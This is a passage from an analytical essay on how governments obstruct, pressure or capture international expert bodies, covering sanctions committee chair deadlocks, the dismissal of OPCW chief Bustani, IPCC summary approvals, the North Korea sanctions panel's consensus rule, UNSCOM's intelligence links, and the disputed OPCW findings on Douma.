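The Iran dispute also disrupted committees unrelated to Iran. Each sanctions committee needs a chair, usually an elected member of the Council, to call meetings, brief the Council and manage requests. The five incoming members agree on a list of chairs with the elected members who are staying, then send it to the five permanent members for approval. Council members treat the list as a package, so a dispute over one committee can leave all of them without a chair.

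Members are supposed to agree provisionally on the list by 1 October of the year before, but according to Security Council Report, they have never met that target. The delays have grown longer. The 2025 list appeared on 29 May 2025, and the 2026 list had not appeared by mid-September 2026, the longest gap since the Council began recording these decisions in 1979.

The United States caused the first problem in the 2026 round. The permanent members received the proposed list by October 2025 and did not respond until late December. The United States then apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee because President Trump was at odds with Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, a dispute unrelated to Haiti or to Colombia's fitness for the job. Colombia gave up its claim in December, and several members expected a deal in January.

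The Iran committee then became the obstacle. China and Russia would not accept a list of chairs that included it, while the United States, Britain, France and their supporters would not accept one that left it out. In the spring Colombia, which was now trying to broker an agreement, proposed that members agree verbally on a chair for the Iran committee, that the committee meet to appoint that person, and that the Council publish a list of all the other chairs. This required a concession from the Western permanent members, who had strongly opposed separating the Iran committee from the rest. Most members agreed to the plan, but China and Russia did not, apparently because it required the Iran committee to meet.

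Until then the two sides shared responsibility for the deadlock, since either could have ended it by conceding one line of the list. After the Western concession, China and Russia bore more of it. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told The National that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions. That motive is his inference, but Russia's refusal to accept the Iran committee and its explanation for refusing are on the record.

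The country holding the Council's presidency each month has acted as caretaker chair. Between March and the end of June, presidents chaired seven informal meetings on expert reports, including those on Libya, Yemen and South Sudan. They have also processed exemption requests. They do only the urgent work, partly because they are busy and partly because some members think that running the committees normally would reduce the pressure for a deal. The committees have therefore gone without briefings from their own experts between reports, and many UN members outside the Council have missed briefings on the experts' findings.

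A caretaker can also act on national policy. China, which held the presidency in May, preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's draft report, so Colombia had to circulate it in June.

On 19 August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 issued a joint protest, which Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members* (2026). They said the deadlock came from a lack of compromise, not a lack of practical solutions, and appealed to "those who continue to withhold agreement" without naming them. Pakistan and Somalia, which had abstained in the votes on Iran, both signed, so even governments that stayed out of the legal dispute objected to its effect on the other committees.

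### Removing the person in charge

Holds work best against panels that need new appointments every year. A permanent organisation such as the OPCW has a Director-General with a fixed term, so a government that wants to remove that person early has to use other means.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 its members reappointed him unanimously, a year early, for a term running until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed. It accused him of financial mismanagement, of demoralising his staff and of taking initiatives that went beyond his role. In March it asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in him but failed to get the necessary majority. It then called for a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

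The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and abstentions did not count, so the 48 governments that voted to dismiss Bustani were enough, although they were just under half of those that took part. Many others evidently wanted neither to defend him against the organisation's largest contributor nor to endorse the case against him.

Bustani challenged the dismissal at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the decision. In Judgment No. 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal disagreed and set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if member states cannot end it whenever they like. It held that they could dismiss a Director-General only in exceptional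 cases such as grave misconduct, and only after a fair hearing before an impartial body, which Bustani had not received. The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

By the time of the judgment, Bustani had been out of office for fifteen months, and the OPCW had a new Director-General. The judgment did not reinstate him, but it gave later Directors-General a precedent to rely on.

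The American campaign to remove Bustani is documented, but the reason for it is disputed. Bustani, who years later joined the critics of the OPCW's Douma report, has said that Washington acted because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraqi membership would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and might have weakened the case for the invasion of March 2003. American officials denied this and cited his management. The OPCW did have serious money problems at the time, partly because member states paid late. The timing and Bustani's unanimous reappointment less than two years earlier support his account, but they don't show what American officials were thinking. The officials could have both lost confidence in his management and disliked his policy. The lack of a fair hearing is a stronger criticism because it holds whatever the motive was.

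Three days before the vote on Bustani, the IPCC replaced its chair. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who worked at the World Bank, had led it since 1997 and had overseen its 2001 assessment, which attributed most of the recent warming to human activity. In a memo to the White House on 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush took office, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002. That month the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson 76 votes to 49.

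The memo proves that an oil company's representative wanted Watson replaced and raised this with the White House, but not that the White House acted because of it. Both wanted the same result, but the administration had its own objections to climate policy and might have opposed Watson without any prompting. It also could not have replaced him alone, because each government had one vote. Pachauri won by 27 votes, and many developing countries had good reason to want the IPCC to have its first chair from the developing world.

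Watson's defeat also differed in procedure from Bustani's dismissal, since Watson was seeking another term and governments were free to choose somebody else. His defeat did not make the IPCC more cautious. Its 2007 assessment, produced under Pachauri, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". Replacing the chair is an unreliable way to change the IPCC's findings, because the chair runs meetings and represents the organisation, while hundreds of authors write the reports.

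Eric Penton-Voak, who later criticised the North Korea panel's consensus rule, had to leave his post as its coordinator in 2023. A sanctions expert has much less protection than a Director-General, because a committee member can obstruct an appointment without bringing a charge or winning a vote. Russia was already trying to narrow the panel's work that year, so a political motive is plausible, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence. The panel continued to report after he left, and in March 2024 it published its account of the *Angara* and the containers shipped from North Korea to Russia.

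## Controlling a panel from inside

A party with a stake in a panel's findings can capture the panel by controlling its members, evidence or wording. A captured panel can have a valid mandate and a full set of experts and still produce a report that suits a government under investigation. Capture is harder to detect than a veto or a hold, because a report still appears and outsiders rarely see the earlier drafts.

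The North Korea panel was open to capture because its experts had to agree on everything they published. Governments can weaken the IPCC's summaries because they approve the wording. The UN inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s depended on governments for staff and intelligence, and the United States used their work as cover for spying.

### The North Korea report of 2018

In early August 2018 the North Korea panel sent its midterm report to the sanctions committee. It was due at the Security Council by 7 September, but Russia held it up at the end of August. According to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* (2018), the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said only that his government disagreed with "certain elements" of it. A diplomat told AFP that Russia objected to a finding that North Korea had already exceeded its oil import limit for the year.

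This objection was partly technical. The limit is in barrels, but governments report deliveries in tons, and the committee did not agree on a conversion formula until January 2021. Côte d'Ivoire, then a Council member, also named the oil calculation as the main obstacle.

According to Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018), the panel apparently accepted some of Russia's amendments and sent the revised text to the Council. Council members then had two days to object before the report could go to all UN members, and the United States objected. It was still blocking the report on 30 October, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018), and the report never came out.

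The two governments argued about it in public on 17 September, as officially recorded in the UN Security Council's *8353rd meeting* (2018). The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that evidence of Russian violations had disappeared from the open section of the report. She said Russia had apparently threatened to block the report's release unless the panel hid this evidence, and she asked Council members to demand the original version. Nebenzia called it a lie that Russia had removed the section on a Russian company. He said the section was still in the report, now in a confidential appendix with some extra details. He added that Russia had answered the panel's questions and had only insisted that the report reflect its answers.

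Haley complained that the evidence was no longer in the open section, and Nebenzia confirmed that part of it was now confidential. A diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Accuses Russia of Covering Up Breaches of N.Korea Sanctions* (2018) also said the new version no longer included some references to Russians accused of breaking sanctions. Russia was entitled to have its answers included, but the panel could have printed them beside the allegations without making the allegations secret.

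Nebenzia argued that all the experts, including the American, had signed the revised report. But under a consensus rule, an expert who refuses to sign blocks the report, so the American may have preferred a weaker report to none. Nebenzia was more convincing when he said that the United States was now pressuring the panel. Washington was refusing to publish a text that the experts had adopted and was demanding another. The United States wanted more disclosure and Russia less, but both were overriding the panel. Because of the American objection, the public officially received neither version.

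Several Council members defended the panel's independence. Poland said that "once established, facts should not be negotiated", and objected that governments had tried to change the conclusions after the panel submitted its report. Nebenzia answered that such changes were normal in the Council's committees. The panel's final report for 2010–2011 had also stayed unpublished because of Chinese concerns.

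### Objections from the panel's own members

In 2018 the pressure came from governments after the experts had finished a draft. Former members also describe obstruction during drafting. Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's coordinator from 2021 to 2023, gave the most direct account at a briefing in Seoul, reported in the Korea JoongAng Daily article *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*. He said that "two colleagues", the Chinese and Russian experts, consistently misused the consensus rule to block conclusions that Beijing or Moscow would dislike, often with "no justification". The panel could still describe violations by companies and individuals in great detail, but he said it could not publish the broader finding that major states were not implementing the sanctions.

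Penton-Voak may have had a grievance, because he had lost his post in a dispute between the permanent members. But Swissinfo's *Analysis-Russian veto points to ‘grim future’ for North Korea sanctions enforcement* found that even the panel's supporters accepted that its work had become more constrained. One commentator it quoted noticed that the latest report hardly mentioned China, although it gave useful detail on finance and North Koreans working abroad.

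The consensus rule could also block findings that supported Russian and Chinese arguments. Both governments have long said that sanctions harm North Korean civilians. In 2022 the experts agreed on the humanitarian effects but not on how to describe them, according to NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions* (2022). The advance copy of their report therefore contained no analysis of the subject.

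The United States put pressure on its own expert too. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, who covered finance for the panel from 2015 to 2019, describes this in an interview with Wit in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*. For a 2019 report, she wrote a section on how hard it was for aid groups to get exemptions from the sanctions. Almost every government except her own praised it. She had also annoyed Western governments in 2017 by reporting that SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries messages between banks, still served North Korean banks under UN sanctions. SWIFT then cut those banks off.

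Both sections appeared, and Kleine-Ahlbrandt thinks she had more freedom because she was not on loan from the US government. She dates the decline in the panel's independence to around 2019. The United States tried to place on the panel someone who had represented it in the sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who reported directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries did the same. If she has the sequence right, the United States helped start the practice that Western critics later blamed on China and Russia.

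### Shorter reports and footnotes

Governments could also limit the length of the reports. NK Pro, a news service on North Korea, interviewed five former panel members in 2020. One of them, Kleine-Ahlbrandt, said that member states had pressed the UN Secretariat to cut the panel's word limit, and that the midterm report of August 2019 was half as long as earlier ones as a result. NK Pro also understood that China had led an effort to cut the maximum for the 2020 midterm report from 20,000 words to 8,000. Former Chinese and Russian members declined to be interviewed, so their explanation is missing.

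A word limit is an effective form of control because the government asking for it does not have to dispute any finding. It can say it wants a clearer or cheaper report, and the experts then have to choose which cases to drop. Another former member told NK Pro that an 8,000-word limit would make highly qualified people wonder why they were bothering and make good experts harder to recruit.

The experts saved some material by moving it to the annexes, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt says are often the most interesting part of the reports. The UN Panel of Experts' final report of March 2021, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021), has 419 pages, and the annexes begin on page 62. The UN circulates the annexes without formal editing and only in the language in which the panel submitted them, so a customs officer who did not read that language would miss evidence that a specialist would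 still find.

An expert who disagrees with a finding can let it through and record the disagreement in a footnote. Green and colleagues write that the Chinese expert did this several times in one report in 2021, which was highly unusual. The panel's midterm report of that September, another *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021), contains footnotes of this kind but does not name the experts involved. In one, six experts say that place names in outside material do not imply any view by the panel on the legal status of a territory, while two maintain a reservation about the wording. In another, two experts say that the nature and technology of the projectiles North Korea launched on 25 March 2021 "were not clear". The main text still describes them as new short-range ballistic missiles, which UN resolutions forbid North Korea to launch.

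These footnotes did far less damage than deletion would have, because readers could still see the majority's finding and how many experts doubted it. However, the missile footnote gave no reason for the doubt, so readers could not judge whether it was technical or political. One of the former members told NK Pro that such wording just meant that the information was politically sensitive or some experts disagreed with the majority.

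### Intelligence from unnamed states

Some of the criticism from Russia and China concerned a real weakness, which even a former panel member who blamed both countries for sabotage acknowledged. The former member told NK Pro that earlier panels had checked every government tip against other sources, but that since about 2017 the panel had relied too much on information from unnamed states. China and Russia could then dismiss a case as one government's allegation. The former member added that almost every country, including South Korea, called the panel unreliable when its own companies were involved.

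The oil finding in the March 2021 report, for example, came from a single unnamed government, which counted at least 121 deliveries of refined petroleum to North Korea in the first nine months of 2020. It did not know how full the tankers were, so it made three estimates. The deliveries came to more than eight times the annual limit of 500,000 barrels if the tankers were 90 per cent full, nearly five times if half full, and over three times if a third full.

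Even the lowest estimate is well above the limit, so uncertainty about the cargo does not affect the conclusion. An error in the number of deliveries might change it, and that number came from the same government. The panel investigated individual tankers with satellite images and tracking data, and wrote to shipowners and ship registries, but it had only one source for the total.

The panel did at least say where the figure came from. In September 2021 it stated more bluntly that it had "not corroborated these assessments" when reporting member states' claims that North Korean traders were still selling munitions and cooperating with Syria and Iran on missiles. Penton-Voak, who joined after the NK Pro interviews, insists that the panel did corroborate the intelligence it used as a starting point. Both accounts may be partly right, since the panel could verify a ship's movements much more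 easily than a covert arms deal.

Under the consensus rule, an expert who distrusted a claim from one government could have it removed instead of asking for a second source or a clear label, which would have been reasonable requests.

### How many objectors it takes

The panel's eight experts decided by unanimity, so a single objection could stop a finding. If the rule had instead required six votes and let dissenters publish their reasons, stopping a finding would have taken three objections.

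| Experts who object | Experts in favour | Unanimity | Six of eight, with recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Finding published | Finding published |
| 1 | 7 | Finding blocked | Finding published with dissent |
| 2 | 6 | Finding blocked | Finding published with dissent |
| 3 | 5 | Finding blocked | Finding blocked |

Two experts who always vote together can block any finding under unanimity, but under the six-vote rule they would need a third objector. If Penton-Voak's description is accurate, the six-vote rule would have let the panel publish the conclusions that his two colleagues blocked, along with their objections.

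Western governments and their allies would not control the panel through their own experts alone. Experts from the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea held five of the eight seats, and they would need a sixth vote from the Chinese expert, the Russian expert or the eighth expert, who came from another country. The eighth expert would have a good deal of power, so both sides would have a reason to influence that appointment. This assumes that experts vote with their governments, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt's career shows is not always true.

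Vacancies could weaken the rule. If a government used a hold to keep one seat empty, two objectors among the remaining seven experts could defeat a finding, because only five votes would be left in favour. Requiring two-thirds of the experts in office would work better. This would still mean six votes on a full panel of eight, but five on a panel of seven and four on a panel of six, so two objectors could not block a finding at any of these sizes.

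Penton-Voak has suggested that experts on a future panel step aside from cases involving their own countries. This would help only if the panel did not require unanimity. Otherwise, the Russian expert could still object to a finding about China, and the Chinese expert to one about Russia.

Unanimity does help a panel answer accusations of bias. When Russia called the panel's work biased in 2024, Aaron Arnold, another former member, could reply in RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that the Russian and Chinese experts had agreed to every report. A report adopted by six votes to two would have been easier to dismiss as the view of one camp. But the unanimous reports did not prevent the veto, and the experts had to leave out evidence to reach agreement. Recorded dissent seems better for a panel that investigates violations, because leaving out a finding can hide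 the violation itself.

All the experts had signed the 2018 report, but the United States blocked it at the next stage, where governments decided. A better voting rule among the experts would not have saved it.

### Governments that approve the wording

At the IPCC, governments openly take part in the writing. When they meet to approve a Summary for Policymakers, the chair puts each sentence on a screen and delegates propose changes. The authors attend and say whether a proposed change still matches the chapters being summarized. The chair moves on once nobody objects.

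In Brussels in April 2007, a dispute arose over a sentence in which the authors expressed "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting natural systems on every continent. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia wanted a weaker rating, and some authors protested. The approved sentence kept the finding but omitted the confidence rating. It was still true, but readers could no longer see how certain the authors were.

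Governments made much larger cuts in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the summary of the Working Group III report on reducing emissions. The authors' draft had figures showing how emissions had changed in countries grouped by income. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which included China. Several developing countries objected. The UN climate treaty of 1992 divides countries into developed and developing, and puts more of the burden on the developed ones. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and a different grouping in the summary might have helped those who wanted to replace the old division. Governments removed the figures and the text that discussed them.

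The section on international cooperation shrank even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on the subject, later complained in a published letter that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the section's text because they would accept nothing that made any government uncomfortable. He wrote that objections from one or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence. He thought the result should be called a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. His account suggests that delegates seldom wanted to record an objection and go ahead, although the rules allow it.

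The developing countries' objection was more than an attempt to hide data. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, argued in the journal *Science* later that year that there is no politically neutral way to group countries. Grouping them by current income highlights the recent growth of China's emissions, while grouping them by past emissions highlights Europe and the United States. Governments could have asked for both groupings. Instead they deleted the figures, which left readers of the summary with less information, although the figures remained in the longer Technical Summary and the chapters.

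Berlin was probably an extreme case. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2016) compared successive versions of the summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. Some of these researchers had helped run an earlier approval session and may have been inclined to defend the process, but the length of a text is easy to check. A longer summary can still be weaker if the additions are qualifications. The comparison, Stavins's complaint and De Pryck's account of authors who resisted changes together suggest that governments regularly influence emphasis and tone but have much less power to introduce a claim the authors consider false.

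Supporters of line-by-line approval say that it binds governments to the result, because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily say later that scientists invented the problem. The best evidence for this is the climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. Nearly 200 governments, including large oil producers, adopted a decision recognising that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019. Both figures came from an IPCC summary that governments had approved nine months earlier, so negotiators did not have to argue about them again. No government had to act on the figures, however, and the United States had shown in 2018 that a country can approve a summary and still refuse to endorse its findings.

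The commitment is worth some softening of the text, as long as the governments don't control the full chapters. The North Korea panel had no such protection, and when its experts left something out, the public usually had no fuller version to consult.

Governments can also weaken a report by delaying it. If the IPCC's seventh assessment misses the 2028 Global Stocktake, governments will have to wait until the next stocktake, in 2033, to use it. They failed to agree on the assessment's timetable in Istanbul in January 2024, in Sofia that summer, in Hangzhou in early 2025 and in Lima in October 2025. Saudi Arabia, India and China were among those that wanted more time, while the European Union, small island states and many of the poorest countries wanted the reports before the stocktake.

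Developing countries have a fair argument for more time to review drafts, since a small ministry may have only one person to read thousands of pages. Many of the countries with the smallest ministries wanted the earlier date, which weakens the argument but does not prove that the others wanted to keep the science out of the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, has an obvious interest in keeping it out, whereas India has also complained for years that IPCC reports rely too heavily on research from rich countries.

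The consensus rule favours delay, because a government that wants a later date only has to keep disagreeing. More than 600 authors held their first joint meeting near Paris in December 2025 without an agreed date for finishing, and the interim measure for 2026 did not set one.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

A government that supplies a panel's staff and intelligence can influence it without objecting to anything. The clearest case is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

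UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and usually kept paying their salaries. The United States also provided a U-2 spy plane and its crew to photograph Iraqi sites, and several governments passed on intelligence. UNSCOM needed this help because few people outside national weapons programmes could recognise a disguised missile plant, and because Iraq was hiding its weapons work. In 1995 the inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported many tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. That July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. In August, after the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, it admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with them.

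UNSCOM then began to study how Iraq was concealing material. From 1996 some of its inspectors carried radio scanners and recorded Iraqi security units' conversations, hoping to hear them move documents or equipment before an inspection. UNSCOM could not decode most of the recordings, so it depended on American, British and Israeli intelligence services. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer who led much of this work and resigned in August 1998, said that the United States took over the operation that year and gave the inspectors little of what it learned. The units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help anyone trying to find or overthrow him.

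The United States also ran an operation that UNSCOM apparently did not know about. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported, based on interviews with American officials and documents, that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system UNSCOM used to send video from its monitoring cameras. The equipment had intercepted Iraqi military communications for nearly three years. American officials had said earlier that year that their intelligence work with UNSCOM served the inspections. This may well have been true of the radio scanners, which UNSCOM had wanted, but it is a poor explanation for equipment that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about.

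Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years. It expelled the American inspectors in November 1997, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by Ritter on the same grounds. The 1999 reports confirmed part of this accusation. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use the inspections to learn about Iraq's security services and Saddam Hussein's movements.

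The spying did not show that UNSCOM's findings were wrong. Iraq itself had confirmed the most important one when it admitted to the biological weapons programme. It had also obstructed inspections long before the eavesdropping began, so the spying cannot be the only reason for its obstruction. But the spying gave Iraq a better reason to refuse cooperation and made it difficult for other governments to defend the inspectors. In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the headquarters of security organisations that the inspectors had studied. Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

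In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 required its staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The staff were to come from as many parts of the world as possible and receive technical and cultural training. The UN now paid the inspectors itself, using money from Iraqi oil sales.

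UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, also changed how it handled intelligence. He accepted tips from governments but said they would get nothing in return except what UNMOVIC reported to the Council. But this gave governments less reason to share secrets, and some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that the new body was losing experienced people.

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Blix later said that intelligence tips had led to finds at only three sites, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The tips came mainly from governments that were sure Iraq had such weapons. Staff on loan from those governments would have found it harder to report that the tips were poor. The United States and Britain went to war before UNMOVIC had finished, and American-led search teams later found no stockpiles either, which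 supports UNMOVIC's work.

The rule in Article 100 alone was not enough to make UNMOVIC independent. The experts on the North Korea panel also had UN contracts that required impartiality, and Penton-Voak says the UN never enforced them. But Blix chose his own inspectors, whereas each permanent member of the Security Council could count on a seat on the North Korea panel and could block any candidate it disliked.

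## The evidence on Douma and the inspectors' dissent

Two OPCW inspectors accused their managers of distorting the organisation's findings on Douma, a Syrian town where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. They argued that the final report left out or played down evidence against a chemical attack. Either political interests had shaped the OPCW's report, or Russia and Syria were using an argument the inspectors had lost internally to attack a sound finding. Which is true depends on chemical traces, the victims' symptoms and the damage to two buildings.

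### The attack and the missing evidence

By early April 2018 Douma, about ten kilometres from Damascus, was the last town in eastern Ghouta that rebels still held. Government forces and their allies had besieged the region for five years. On the night of 7 April, during heavy shelling, videos appeared online showing bodies in an apartment block, many with foam around the mouth and nose. Rebel groups blamed the government, and the government accused one rebel group, Jaysh al-Islam, of fabricating the incident. The rebels soon gave up the town. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the reported attack, before any inspector had seen the buildings in Douma.

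The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reached Damascus the same day but did not enter Douma until 21 April. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) explains that Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines, explosives and rebel sleeper cells, and that the UN's security representative agreed with them. When UN security staff went to look at the sites on 17 or 18 April (the report gives both dates), a hostile crowd confronted their escort, and attackers fired guns and threw a grenade. The danger was evidently real, so the delay is not evidence of a cover-up, although Syria and Russia controlled the area while the inspectors waited.

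By then residents had buried the dead. The inspectors examined no bodies and had no autopsy records. On 26 April the OPCW asked Syria for help exhuming victims, and Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions. The OPCW then dropped the idea because so much time had passed. Syria later complained, in an exchange published by the OPCW (2019), that the organisation had never followed up. Neither side seems to have pushed hard to have the bodies examined, though this was the one examination that might have established the cause of death.

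Both scenes had also changed. On the roof terrace of the apartment block, which the OPCW calls Location 2, someone had already moved a yellow gas cylinder several times and taken a sample from it. A metal frame and fins visible in early videos had disappeared. In a bedroom in another building, Location 4, someone had apparently cleaned white powder off a second cylinder. At the apartment block, Syrian officials did not open some locked flats that the team wanted to see, saying they had no authority to force the doors.

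The team asked Syria to move the cylinders to a store where the team could seal them. Syria first refused, saying it needed them for a criminal investigation, but let the team seal them in early June and kept custody of them. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air strike the month before had destroyed both. The OPCW's Director-General told member states that inspectors had last seen the cylinders at a site about 60 kilometres away, and that Syria had moved them without the required permission. Their loss removed the best physical evidence for testing either account of the attack, including Syria's claim that rebels had staged it.

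### Traces of chlorine

The mission gathered 129 samples and sent 44 of them to outside laboratories. The laboratories found neither nerve agents nor their breakdown products, which is strong evidence against early reports of sarin.

Chlorine gas breaks down too quickly for inspectors to find it two weeks later, so they looked for compounds it leaves behind. The mission's argument rested mainly on two compounds in wood, bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. When chlorine gas meets moisture, it produces hydrogen chloride and hypochlorous acid. Hydrogen chloride reacts with alpha-pinene, a natural ingredient of softwood, to form bornyl chloride, and hypochlorous acid reacts with phenol to form trichlorophenol.

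| Possible source | Could it leave bornyl chloride? | Could it leave trichlorophenol? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrochloric acid, phosgene or cyanogen chloride | Yes | No |
| Household bleach | Unlikely on its own | Yes |

The entry on bleach and bornyl chloride is an inference from basic chemistry, since bleach is alkaline and does not give off hydrogen chloride. The other entries follow the mission's report. Chlorine gas is the simplest explanation for finding both compounds. Someone faking an attack could have used bleach and acid, although mixing them also produces chlorine gas. The inspectors saw no signs of bleach at either site, and metal fittings in the bedroom flat had corroded. They concluded that there were reasonable grounds to think chlorine gas had been present.

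The laboratories found bornyl chloride in only two samples, a wooden support under a water tank in the basement of the apartment block and a damp slat under the bedroom cylinder. They found trichlorophenol in every wood sample they analysed, but it is weaker evidence because it also has industrial uses, including as a wood preservative. The report says that the chlorinated compounds it relied on are "not naturally present in the environment", but one of its annexes says that many such compounds exist in the background and that control samples from unexposed places were therefore important.

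The closest thing to a control in the published results is dust from a tunnel leading to the hospital. This dust also contained trichlorophenol, yet the report says the tunnel held no chemicals relevant to the allegation. The dust may have come into contact with chlorine, since some witnesses saw a yellow-green cloud near the tunnel entrance. Even so, the report needs to explain why it treats trichlorophenol as a sign of chlorine elsewhere but as irrelevant in the tunnel.

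One laboratory also measured chloride on the cylinders. A wipe from the thread of the roof cylinder gave 13,000 parts per million and one from the nozzle of the bedroom cylinder gave 15,000, compared with 1,100 on a kitchen wall in the apartment block. The cylinders had therefore probably held chlorine, but the measurements do not show whether the cylinders fell from a helicopter or someone carried them upstairs.

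### Two accounts from witnesses

The mission interviewed 39 people, 13 of them in Damascus, who gave two very different accounts. Some hospital staff said their patients were suffering from smoke and dust after the shelling. One witness said a man who did not work at the hospital ran in shouting "Chemical! Chemical!", and that people then panicked and began washing the patients. Some witnesses said as many as 50 bodies lay in the emergency department, while others said nobody had died there that day.

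Other witnesses had been sheltering in basements near the apartment block. They said they heard objects fall at about 19:00 without the usual explosion, then smelled something like chlorine cleaning products but much stronger. They began coughing and struggled to breathe. Several said that people who went west or reached a roof mostly survived, while many who stayed in the building or headed for the hospital tunnel died. Witnesses put the death toll at 43.

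Parts of both stories may be true. The shelling produced smoke casualties. The staff who described a chemical attack said that only three of the 43 bodies reached the hospital that night and the other 40 arrived the next morning. A doctor on the evening shift could therefore have treated many people with dust in their lungs and seen very few gas victims.

The report combines all the interviews and does not show which statements came from Damascus. The OPCW said this protected witnesses, but it also prevents readers from checking whether people interviewed under government control were more likely to deny an attack, or people interviewed abroad more likely to allege one. The mission could have given totals for each group without identifying anyone.

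Blood tests did little to show whether chlorine was used. Al-Bab's *OPCW finds possible use chlorine no evidence sarin Douma* (2018) notes that investigators collected 12 of the biomedical samples and received the other 31 from third parties. The published plasma tests were for nerve agents. Most known chemical signs of chlorine exposure disappear from the body within three days, so negative results are almost no evidence against chlorine exposure.

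### The engineering studies and the conclusion

The rebels had no aircraft, so if the cylinders were dropped from the air, the Syrian government or its Russian ally was almost certainly responsible. If someone had placed them by hand, the claim of a staged attack would be much more plausible. The mission had no mandate to assign blame, but its engineering findings strongly implied who was responsible.

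The roof cylinder lay with its nozzle over a round hole in the concrete terrace. The roof and walls above the terrace were also damaged. The mission's experts concluded that the cylinder had struck them first and lost speed, then hit the terrace hard enough to break the concrete but not to pass through it.

The bedroom cylinder was lying on a bed under a hole of about 166 by 105 centimetres. Without its metal frame, the cylinder was about 140 centimetres long and 35 wide. The experts thought it had landed flat on the roof, gone through, hit the bedroom floor at a lower speed and then bounced or slid onto the bed.

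Experts from three countries produced separate studies using different methods and software, which reduces the risk that one bad assumption affected all the results. But the OPCW published only summaries and selected images, too little for an outside engineer to repeat the calculations.

On 1 March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds that the use of a toxic chemical as a weapon took place". It said the chemical contained reactive chlorine and was "likely molecular chlorine". It described the cylinders only as a possible source. The mission used "reasonable grounds" to mean a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, tending to show that an event had happened. UN inquiries commonly use this standard, which is much lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court.

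The mission said it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical without samples from the bodies or autopsy records, so it did not conclude that chlorine had killed the 43 people. In the later argument, people on both sides often treated the report as more definite than it was.

### Ian Henderson's assessment of the cylinders

Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer and inspection team leader, worked on the Douma case in Syria, though his exact role in the mission later became part of the dispute. He wrote his own engineering assessment, dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report came out. He concluded that both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His assessment leaked that May.

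Henderson thought a mortar shell or rocket had made the hole in the terrace. He pointed to marks on the walls that looked like fragment damage, concrete that had broken away below the hole, scorching in the room underneath and similar holes in nearby roofs. This was his most important argument, because a falling cylinder is very unlikely to come to rest with its nozzle over an existing hole. If a shell had made the hole, somebody had almost certainly put the cylinder beside it.

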